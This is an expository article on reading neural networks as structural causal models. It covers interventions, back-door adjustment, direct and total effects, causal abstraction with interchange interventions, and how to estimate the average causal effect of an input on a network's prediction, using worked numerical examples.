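# Neural networks as structural causal models: measuring learned causal effects and matching them to domain knowledge

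## Structural causal models, interventions and kinds of causal effect

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that describe how each variable in a system depends on its causes. A trained neural network has the same form, since it computes its prediction as a function of its inputs. An input's learned effect is the change in the prediction when we set that input to a new value. This may differ from the true effect, which is the change in the real outcome if someone changed the same quantity in the world.

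Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, illustrate the gap with body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Suppose a network predicts it from facts such as the miles a person runs each week, daily calorie intake, education and the number of dogs in the household. Eating more raises body mass. But if the training data come from very active runners, high calorie intake goes with low body mass, because people who run a lot also eat a lot. A network fitted to such data may learn that eating more makes people thinner. Its predictions can still be accurate for runners, but they go wrong for people who eat a lot and do not run.

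The two remaining questions are what effect the network has learned and how its trainers can make that effect agree with expert knowledge. Both depend on the definition of "effect", because effects calculated under different definitions can differ even in sign. The definitions in use today owe most to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Equations and interventions

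*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) defines a structural causal model with observed variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and noise variables $U$, which stand for everything the model leaves out. Each observed variable has an equation, $X_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ are its parents, the observed variables that directly cause it. The model also includes a probability distribution over $U$. All the randomness comes from this noise, so once the values of $U$ are fixed, the equations determine every observed variable. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must have no loops.

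An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. Pearl writes this as $do(X = x)$. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes it as replacing the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes only the arrows into $X$.

Setting $X$ to $x$ differs from conditioning on $X = x$, which only selects the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate the difference with ice-cream sales and crime. Both go up in hot weather, so days with poor ice-cream sales tend to have little crime. Closing every ice-cream shop would also lower sales, but it would not change crime. $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average outcome among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, while $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average outcome if $X$ were set to $x$ in every case.

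Temperature is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even where neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. In the body-mass example, owning dogs may lead people to walk more, and walking lowers body mass, so miles walked mediate the effect of owning dogs. Two otherwise identical people who walk the same distance should then get the same prediction, whether or not they own dogs.

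The data do not show which variables are confounders and which are mediators. A common rule of thumb calls a variable a possible confounder if it correlates with both the cause and the outcome, but Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that mediators also correlate with both. He concludes that every causal claim drawn from observation rests on some causal assumption that observation cannot test. Researchers write those assumptions down in the graph.

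### Back-door adjustment

Given a graph, it is often possible to work out the result of an intervention without performing one. The trick is to compare like with like. Take a set of variables $S$, look at how $Y$ varies with $X$ among cases that share the same value of $S$, and then average over the values of $S$ in the whole population:

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_s E[Y \mid X = x, S = s]\; P(S = s)$$

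Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work this through for a drug, with sex as the confounder. Among men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 87% of those who did not. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. The sample of 700 had 357 men and 343 women. Weighting the recovery rates by those shares gives 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did, so the drug's average causal effect is about five percentage points. The drug looks harmful when the same data are pooled across sexes.

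The formula is valid when $S$ satisfies the back-door criterion, which requires that $S$ contain nothing that $X$ affects and that it block every back-door path, meaning every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow pointing into $X$. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path through which influence or correlation would otherwise flow. A path is already blocked if it contains a collider, a variable where two of the path's arrows meet head to head, but adjusting for the collider, or for something it causes, opens the path.

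The ban on adjusting for variables that $X$ affects matters in practice because it is natural to want to control for everything. If a drug works partly by changing blood pressure, and researchers adjust for blood pressure measured at the end of the study, they remove part of the effect they set out to measure.

Adjustment also requires the data to satisfy positivity. The formula uses the average outcome at $X = x$ for every group $s$ that occurs, so each group must have some chance of showing that value: $P(X = x \mid S = s) > 0$ wherever $P(S = s) > 0$. If every heavy runner in a sample eats a lot, there are no outcomes to average for heavy runners on a small diet. A neural network will still return a number for such a person, but with no data to support it.

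### Direct, natural and total effects

Adjustment as described so far recovers the total effect of $X$ along all routes, but often only one route is of interest. To separate the routes, Pearl writes $Y_x(u)$ for the value $Y$ would take in case $u$ under $do(X = x)$, where $u$ stands for all the noise values that define the case. Below, $x^*$ is a baseline value of $X$, and $M$ stands for the mediators. (Pearl calls them $Z$, but $Z$ has another meaning in the worked example.) The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared at a conference in 2001.

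The total effect lets everything downstream of $X$ respond:

$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The controlled direct effect compares the same two values of $X$ while a second intervention holds the mediators at a chosen level $m$:

$$CDE_m = E[Y_{x,m}] - E[Y_{x^*,m}]$$

Pearl's formal version fixes all the other direct causes of $Y$, whether or not they are mediators. The natural direct effect also changes $X$ and keeps the mediators still, but it keeps them, for each case separately, at the value they would have had under the baseline:

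$$NDE = E[Y_{x,M_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

One of Pearl's examples shows how the controlled and natural direct effects can differ. A drug gives a patient headaches, so he takes aspirin if and only if he gets the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The controlled direct effect is positive when his aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, because the drug then helps him. The natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps his aspirin at the level he would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. The total effect is positive because getting the drug leads him to take the aspirin that makes it work.

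The natural indirect effect, $E[Y_{x^*,M_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$, is the effect of withholding the drug but giving the patient the aspirin he would have taken with it. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, this effect is also zero. The natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero while the total effect is positive, because the drug and aspirin work only in combination. A linear model has no such interactions, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total, and the controlled and natural direct effects are equal.

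The natural direct effect is the hardest of these to measure, since it calls for each person's mediator value without treatment and the same person's outcome with it. An experiment on two separate groups does not supply that pair. Some assumptions get around the problem. If the noise terms are independent and nothing confounds the effect of $X$ on $M$, Pearl shows that

$$NDE = \sum_m \big(E[Y \mid x, m] - E[Y \mid x^*, m]\big)\, P(m \mid x^*)$$

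which is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is under the baseline.

Kancheti and colleagues illustrate these effects with an imagined trial of a drug that lowers body mass and also changes how much people exercise. If the organisers give every participant a gym membership, and everyone therefore exercises adequately, the trial measures a controlled direct effect. If they do not intervene on exercise, it measures the total effect. If they give memberships only to people who already exercised, Kancheti and colleagues take the result to be the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect at people's usual level of exercise. This last interpretation seems optimistic, because a membership does not stop the drug from changing people's exercise habits, and the earlier problem of observing the same person twice remains.

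### Networks, losses and gradients

A feedforward network computes its prediction in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant and applies a simple, usually nonlinear, function. The last layer outputs the prediction $\hat{Y} = f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures prediction error. For a numerical outcome, the loss is usually the squared error averaged over the $N$ training examples, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (f(x^j) - y^j)^2$. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses only this procedure. The loss compares predictions with outcomes and has no term for causes, so a network can fit the runners' data well and still get the effect of calories backwards.

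The gradient with respect to an input, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the prediction changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the weights and all other inputs stay fixed. It differs from the gradient used in training, which is taken with respect to the weights. Software can compute it quickly with the chain rule. Chattopadhyay and colleagues relate it to the effect of an intervention on a single case, in the limit of a very small change, provided that the inputs do not cause one another. If they do, the gradient still describes a direct effect but leaves out the effects of $x_i$ that pass through other inputs.

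### A four-variable example

The appendix of Kancheti and colleagues contains a small artificial system in which all of these quantities have exact values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
W &= N(0, 1) \\
Z &= -2W + N(4, 1) \\
X &= 0.5Z + N(2, 1) \\
Y &= 2X + Z + W + N(0, 0.1)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each $N(a, b)$ is a separate draw of normally distributed noise with mean $a$ and spread $b$. Kancheti and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.1 is a variance or a standard deviation, but the effects are the same either way. They use the system to see what happens when an expert supplies a wrong slope for $X$, and the only true effect they state is that of $X$, which is 2. The other effects can be calculated from the equations. In a linear system, the effect along one path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over all paths that follow the arrows from cause to outcome.

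| Variable | Paths to $Y$ | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $X \to Y$: 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $Z$ | $Z \to Y$: 1; $Z \to X \to Y$: 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $W$ | $W \to Y$: 1; $W \to Z \to Y$: −2 × 1 = −2; $W \to Z \to X \to Y$: −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2 | 1 | −3 |

The system also shows confounding. $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $X$ through $Z$ while also affecting $Y$ directly. As a result, $Y$ rises by 8/3 (about 2.67) for each unit of $X$ in the raw data, although setting $X$ one unit higher would raise $Y$ by exactly 2. Adjusting for $Z$ and $W$ removes the confounding. Among cases that share the values $z$ and $w$, the average of $Y$ is $2x + z + w$. Since $Z$ has mean 4 and $W$ has mean 0, averaging over them gives $E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = 2x + 4$. Estimating the total effect of $Z$ on $Y$ requires adjusting only for $W$, because $X$ is a mediator of that effect.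 Estimating the total effect of $W$ requires no adjustment, because $W$ has no causes in the model.

When every noise term is at its mean, $W = 0$, $Z = 4$, $X = 4$ and $Y = 12$. If we set $W$ to 1 and let the other variables change in response, $Z$ falls to 2, $X$ falls to 3, and $Y$ falls by 3 to 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. If we instead set $W$ to 1 but hold $Z$ and $X$ at 4, $Y$ rises by 1 to 13.

Real effects can split in the same way. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its direct effect raises the risk while its indirect effect lowers it. The direct effect is more stable because it does not depend on how likely a group of women is to become pregnant. The total effect is what a population would experience if more women took the pill and otherwise lived as they do now.

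This difference matters when correcting a network. The function that best predicts $Y$ from all three inputs is $2x + z + w$, and its gradient with respect to $W$ is +1, which is the correct direct effect. An expert who has seen experiments in which raising $W$ by one lowered $Y$ by three might well conclude that the network has the sign wrong, but forcing the gradient to −3 would make the direct effect false.

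## How a trained network is read as a structural causal model

Chattopadhyay and colleagues turn a network into a structural causal model by treating every neuron as a variable. A neuron's structural equation is the computation the network already performs there. They prove that every feedforward network has such a model (Proposition 1). Each neuron above the input layer is a function of the neurons in the layer below, so those neurons are its parents. The arrows only run upwards, so the graph has no loops. The input neurons have no parents inside the network, and their equations are $x_i = f_i(u_i)$, where the noise $u_i$ stands for whatever outside the network produced that value.

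All the randomness therefore enters through the inputs. The proof gives each input its own independent noise, but elsewhere the paper allows one noise variable to affect several inputs. Inputs can then be correlated, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph are, without one causing another.

Training data usually contain only inputs and outputs, so Corollary 1.1 removes the hidden neurons. The reduction starts with the output's equation and replaces each hidden neuron in it with that neuron's own equation, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. In the graph, this means deleting each hidden neuron and drawing arrows from its parents to its children.

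As an example, take a network that predicts $Y$ in the four-variable example from $X$ and $Z$, without access to $W$. It has two hidden units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\; x + 0.6z) \\
h_2 &= \max(0,\; x) \\
\hat{y} &= h_1 + h_2 + 1.6
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Substituting the hidden units into the last line gives

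$$\hat{y} = \max(0,\; x + 0.6z) + \max(0,\; x) + 1.6$$

When $x$ and $x + 0.6z$ are both positive, which happens in about 99% of cases, this simplifies to $2x + 0.6z + 1.6$. The weights are hand-picked to make this the best prediction of $Y$ from these two inputs. Before the substitution, $X$ has arrows to both hidden units, $Z$ has an arrow to $h_1$, and both hidden units have arrows to $\hat{Y}$. Afterwards, the only arrows are $X \to \hat{Y}$ and $Z \to \hat{Y}$.

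The full and reduced models give the same prediction under every intervention on an input. At $x = 4$ and $z = 4$, the hidden units are 6.4 and 4, and the prediction is 12. Setting $x$ to 3 changes the hidden units to 5.4 and 3 and the prediction to 10, and the reduced model also gives 6 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 10. The full model also covers interventions on hidden units, such as setting $h_2$ to 0 at the original inputs, which gives a prediction of 8. The reduced model cannot represent this intervention because it no longer contains $h_2$.

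### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Drawn as a single network, it contains a loop because the hidden state is its own parent. A causal model with loops may not determine a unique probability distribution for its variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this problem by unfolding the network in time, drawing a separate copy for each step with an arrow from each hidden state to the next. The unfolded network has no loops, so Proposition 1 applies. Substituting away the hidden states leaves arrows from each input to the outputs at the same and later steps.

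This works as long as all the inputs come from outside the network. When each step's outputs serve as the next step's inputs, an early input causes later ones, which breaks the assumption that the inputs do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network of this kind on NASA flight records to predict an aircraft's trajectory, and language models generate text in much the same way.

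Suppose a network predicts the next value in a sequence as half the current input plus a fifth of the previous input, and we raise the first input by 1. If the second input comes from recorded data, it stays the same and the second prediction rises by 0.2. If the second input is the network's own first prediction, that input rises by 0.5, and the second prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45. For networks with this kind of feedback, Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set the input, rerun the network on every training sequence so that the later inputs can change, and then average the results.

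### The prediction and the real outcome

The construction so far does not include the real outcome $Y$. Kancheti and colleagues put $Y$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ in the same graph. In their example with three inputs, $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause $Y$. All three inputs have arrows to $\hat{Y}$ because the network uses every input it receives. $Y$ has a noise term, but $\hat{Y}$ does not, because the inputs completely determine $\hat{Y}$.

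$X_3$ has an arrow to the prediction but none to the outcome. In Kancheti and colleagues' graph, it affects $Y$ through $X_2$ but has no direct effect, so their statement that it does not cause $Y$ is slightly too strong. $X_3$ may still have a direct effect on the network's prediction. The best possible predictor in this graph would not depend on $X_3$, which adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known, but a network trained on a finite sample will usually depend on every input at least slightly.

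The graph has no arrow between $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$. Training uses past outcomes to choose the weights, but once the weights are fixed, changing a person's outcome does not change the prediction for that person. The learned effect therefore comes from $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i = x)]$ and the true effect from $E[Y \mid do(X_i = x)]$.

The learned effect is much easier to find. A hidden confounder of $X_i$ and $\hat{Y}$ would have to influence the prediction without going through the recorded inputs, which is impossible because those inputs are the only parents of $\hat{Y}$. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that hidden confounding is never a problem between an input and the prediction. Their conclusion is clearly right for direct effects, which anyone can find by changing one input and rerunning the network.

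The total effect of $X_1$ on the prediction depends on how $X_2$ would respond if someone set $X_1$. If an unrecorded factor affects both variables, data on how $X_2$ varies with $X_1$ do not show that response. Kancheti and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the noise terms of their variables are independent.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the prediction. In the two-input network above, $W$ causes both $Z$ and $Y$ but is missing from the inputs, so it is a hidden confounder of $Z$ and $Y$, though not of $Z$ and $\hat{Y}$. Raising $Z$ by one with $X$ held fixed raises the prediction by exactly 0.6, while in the world, raising $Z$ by one with $X$ and $W$ held fixed raises $Y$ by 1. The two differ because $W$ tends to be low when $Z$ is high, so the network uses $Z$ partly as a stand-in for $W$. The slope of 0.6 is right for prediction but wrong as an estimate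 of the true effect, and no test of the network alone could reveal the error.

### Is the causal reading trivial?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that networks can be "trivially interpreted as SCMs", but so can a spreadsheet formula. If every function qualifies, it is fair to ask what we learn by calling a network a causal model, since $do(x = 3)$ just means entering 3 as the input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point about circuits, which are parts of a network. It treats an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model of it, and notes that any circuit is then an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

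The objection is correct that the causal reading reveals no new facts about the network's computation. The reading is useful because it separates several quantities that people might all call "the effect on the prediction". In data from the four-variable example, the two-input network's average prediction rises by about 8/3 for each unit of $X$, because cases with high $X$ tend to have high $Z$ too. Raising $X$ by one unit while holding $Z$ fixed raises the prediction by only 2. Raising $Z$ by one unit raises the prediction by 0.6 if $X$ is held fixed, and by 0.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6 if $X$ responds to $Z$ as it does in the world.

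These numbers depend on different assumptions. The direct effects, 2 and 0.6, follow from the network's weights. The 8/3 also requires the joint distribution of the inputs, but no causal assumptions. The 1.6 requires knowing that $Z$ causes $X$ and by how much, which can't be determined from the weights. Even someone who treats the network as just a function has to choose among these numbers before claiming that an input matters.

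### Neural causal models

A trained predictor is a causal model of its own output, whereas *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies networks meant to imitate the causal model of the world. In these neural causal models, a separate feedforward network computes each variable from its parents and random noise between 0 and 1. Variables with a hidden common cause share a noise term.

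Xia and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same observational data, the same results under every intervention and the same answers to counterfactual questions. This does not guarantee that a neural causal model trained only on observational data will predict interventions correctly, even with unlimited data.

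They also prove that this almost never works. For all but a measure-zero set of true causal models, there is a neural causal model that fits the observational data perfectly but makes different predictions about interventions or counterfactuals. For example, suppose two coins always land the same way, with heads half the time. The second coin might copy the first, or a shared noise term might decide both. Both models fit the data perfectly, but if someone sets the first coin to heads, the second always shows heads in the copying model and only half the time in the shared-noise model.

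A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes a perfect fit. Xia and colleagues instead build the causal graph into the model. Each variable's network receives only that variable's parents in the graph, and variables share noise only where the graph allows a hidden common cause. They prove that these restricted models obey the graph's constraints and can still represent all the interventions of the true model. Even with the graph, the data may leave some effects undetermined, so they provide an algorithm that decides whether the data and graph determine a particular effect and, if so, estimates it.

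### Matching hidden units to an algorithm

Causal abstraction keeps the hidden neurons that Corollary 1.1 removes. Researchers use it to test whether a network works internally like a simpler algorithm, which they also write as a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which looks for understandable algorithms inside networks.

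The basic test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then run the base again with some hidden units set to their values from the source run. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested cases in which the outputs match.

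Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of an algorithm with four binary inputs. It first checks whether $x_1 = x_2$ and whether $x_3 = x_4$, then outputs 1 if the two checks give the same answer. In their small ReLU network, two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the pair of units corresponds to the algorithm's first check. With the base input 1, 1, 0, 0, both checks succeed and the output is 1. With the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first check fails. Copying the two units' values from the source run into the base run should change the output to 0, and it does.

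*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction also requires each of these variables to have its own separate block of the network's variables. But real networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates and swaps values along a few of the new directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the method as keeping the network's weights frozen and training the rotation until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs.

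Interchange intervention training instead adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss that compares its output with the algorithm's after each swap. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary teacher–student training, in which a student network only learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Interchange training aims to make the student's internal steps match the teacher's as well. It requires a known algorithm with intermediate variables, but an expert on body mass may know only that eating more should raise the prediction.

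### When any network matches any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it if the alignment map can be any reversible function. The alignment map translates hidden activations into new coordinates before a swap, and distributed alignment search restricts it to rotations. Without any restriction, a successful match means little, because every network that solves the task would pass. The proof requires the set of possible inputs to be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

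The proof works because each hidden state identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore be chosen so that every swap produces a state that gives the output the algorithm requires. This result does not undermine the learned effects of inputs on predictions, since Sutter and colleagues keep the inputs and outputs fixed and vary only how the map treats the hidden layers.

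Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. In another test, on a small network that compared pairs of inputs, accuracy passed 80% before any training.

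Restricting the map to linear functions gave more believable results on the language task, with accuracy rising roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction is justified only if the network represents the relevant concepts linearly, and there is evidence that some networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. In other cases, they think researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to make that trade-off.

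Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of cases. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* responds to Sutter and colleagues by proposing that linguistic theory should supply the structures that researchers look for. This would reduce the number of arbitrary hypotheses, but the map itself would still need limits because the theorem covers sensible algorithms as well as silly ones.

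*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. In its thought experiment, a language model is given an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single "feature". Swapping that feature between sentences makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender that way.

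They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for addition has a variable for whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so swapping the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The researchers could not find such a variable in the model using rotations, but they found one using a slightly more flexible linear map, and the swaps had the predicted effect. They then removed the two directions they had found with the map. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs of directions. This is strong evidence that Llama does not need those directions to add, but it is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

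## Measuring the effect of an input on the prediction

Measuring an input's effect on the prediction needs no map from neurons to concepts, because the inputs and the output already have fixed meanings. For one case with inputs $u_1, \dots, u_d$, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect of setting $x_i$ to $\alpha$ as the resulting change in the prediction:

$$ICE = f(u_1, \dots, \alpha, \dots, u_d) - f(u_1, \dots, u_i, \dots, u_d)$$

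If $\alpha = u_i + \varepsilon$, dividing the change in the prediction by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which can miss large effects. Suppose the prediction equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the prediction from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by starting from a baseline input $x'$ and following a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance the input has moved:

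$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues test this on $f(a, b) = ab$ with the baseline (2, 2). At the input (3, 5), $a$ has moved by 1 and $b$ averages 3.5 along the line from the baseline, so $a$ receives 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. Similarly, $b$ has moved by 3 and $a$ averages 2.5, so $b$ receives 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The two add up to 11, the difference between the prediction of 15 and the baseline prediction of 4. At (3, 100), $b$ averages 51, so $a$ receives 51. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because $a$ rises from 2 to 3 in both cases.

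### The average causal effect

Their alternative averages over the other inputs:

$$ACE_{do(x_i = \alpha)} = E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \frac{1}{h - l}\int_l^h E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x_i = t)]\, dt$$

The first term is the average prediction when $x_i$ is set to $\alpha$ in every case. The second term is the baseline, which averages the first term over the input's whole range, from $l$ to $h$. Every value counts equally because we usually do not know which values someone would choose.

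Suppose $b$ averages 5 in the data and $a$ ranges from 0 to 4. Setting $a$ to 3 gives an average prediction of 15, and the average over the range of $a$ is 10. The average causal effect of $a = 3$ is therefore 5, whatever the value of $b$ for a particular input.

| Measure for $a$ when $f = ab$ | Input (3, 5) | Input (3, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients from (2, 2) | 3.5 | 51 |
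| Average causal effect of $a = 3$ | 5 | 5 |

The last row is not obviously the best one. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the prediction when $b$ is 5 and 100 when $b$ is 100, and someone explaining a single prediction would want to know that. The average effect describes the network's behaviour over a population. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually makes no sense, because each rests on different assumptions about what to measure, and that seems right for this example.

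The choice of baseline also affects the result. If a network has learned $2x + z + w$ in the four-variable example, averaging over $Z$ and $W$ gives $2\alpha + 4$. When $X$ ranges from 0 to 8, the baseline is 12 and the average causal effect of $x = 6$ is +4. If one stray record extends the range to 20, the baseline rises to 24 and the effect of $x = 6$ becomes −8. An effect of zero can also mislead, since it occurs at the middle of the range even though the slope is 2 everywhere. Comparing two settings is safer because the baseline cancels. Moving $X$ from 5 to 6 adds 2 with either range.

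Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow a single chosen value as the baseline, and *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the effect with such a baseline. An earlier measure, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), compares an intervention with no intervention.

The first term of the average causal effect is what statisticians call partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in 2001 for plotting how a model's predictions vary with one input. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes the calculation, which replaces the input's value in every row of the data with the same number and averages the predictions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added the causal justification that this average equals $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ if the inputs do not cause one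 another. In the four-variable example the inputs do cause one another, so the average gives $W$ a slope of +1, its direct effect, rather than its total effect of −3.

### Effects that cancel out

Averaging can hide an effect completely. Let $f(a, b) = a(b - 5)$, where $b$ again averages 5. The average prediction is zero for any value of $a$, so the average causal effect of $a$ is zero everywhere. But raising $a$ by 1 raises the prediction by 4 where $b = 9$ and lowers it by 4 where $b = 1$. It has no effect only where $b$ is exactly 5. If $a$ were the dose of a drug, the average would make the drug look useless even though the network predicts that it helps some patients and harms others.

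*Contrastive ACE* (2021) argues that measures of individual effects neglect interactions, and therefore prefers the average causal effect. In the example $a(b - 5)$, however, only the individual effects show the interaction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends plotting individual curves alongside the average. Each curve shows how the prediction for one person changes as one input varies, and the average of the curves is the partial dependence plot. For $a(b - 5)$, the individual curves would be a fan of straight lines, some rising and some falling, around a flat average.

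### Estimating the average effect

The direct way to estimate $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ is to set $x_i$ to $\alpha$ in all $n$ training rows and average the $n$ predictions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this is slow and that the estimate has high variance when there are many inputs. The variance objection is weak because the error of an average depends on the number of rows and how much the predictions vary, not directly on the number of inputs. Hooker and Mentch, who are otherwise critical of partial dependence, describe such averages as statistically very stable.

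To save time, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network near the average input by a second-order Taylor expansion, which uses the network's value, slopes and curvature at that one point. Let $\mu$ be the vector of input means, $\Sigma$ the matrix of their covariances and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of the network's second derivatives. The slopes drop out because deviations from the mean average to zero, which leaves

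$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\mu)\,\Sigma\big)$$

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the means and covariances of the inputs once, from the training data.
2. Replace the mean of $x_i$ with $\alpha$, and set every entry in its row and column of $\Sigma$ to zero. Under the intervention $x_i$ is a constant, so it no longer varies with anything. The other entries stay the same, because the inputs supposedly do not cause one another.
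3. Evaluate the formula, and repeat for evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ between $l$ and $h$.
4. Fit a polynomial to the results by Bayesian regression, using Bayesian model selection to choose its degree. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this polynomial a causal regressor.
5. Integrate the polynomial over the range to get the baseline, and subtract it.

For example, suppose $f(a, b) = ab^2$, where $b$ has mean 5 and variance 4, and we set $a$ to 3. The prediction at the mean is 3 × 25 = 75. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is $2a = 6$, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12 and the total is 87. This total is exact because the function is quadratic in $b$. If $a$ and $b$ had a covariance of 2 in the data and we forgot to set it to zero, the formula would wrongly add another 20.

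Once fitted, the polynomial gives the average effect at any value of $\alpha$ without running the network again. Its predictive variance shows where the fit is uncertain and needs more points.

Calculating the Hessian takes roughly one backward pass through the network per input, so with $k$ inputs each value of $\alpha$ takes about $k$ passes, compared with $n$ for the direct average. This saves computation when the training rows far outnumber the inputs, but images have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

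For these, Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid calculating the Hessian. They break $\Sigma$ down into eigenvectors $e_r$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, and define $v_r = \sqrt{\lambda_r}\, e_r$. The trace is then the sum of the network's curvatures along the directions $v_r$, and each curvature needs predictions at only three points:

$$v_r^T H v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu + \varepsilon v_r) + f(\mu - \varepsilon v_r) - 2f(\mu)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

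They tried this on a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each computation took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04, and the results nearly matched the exact ones.

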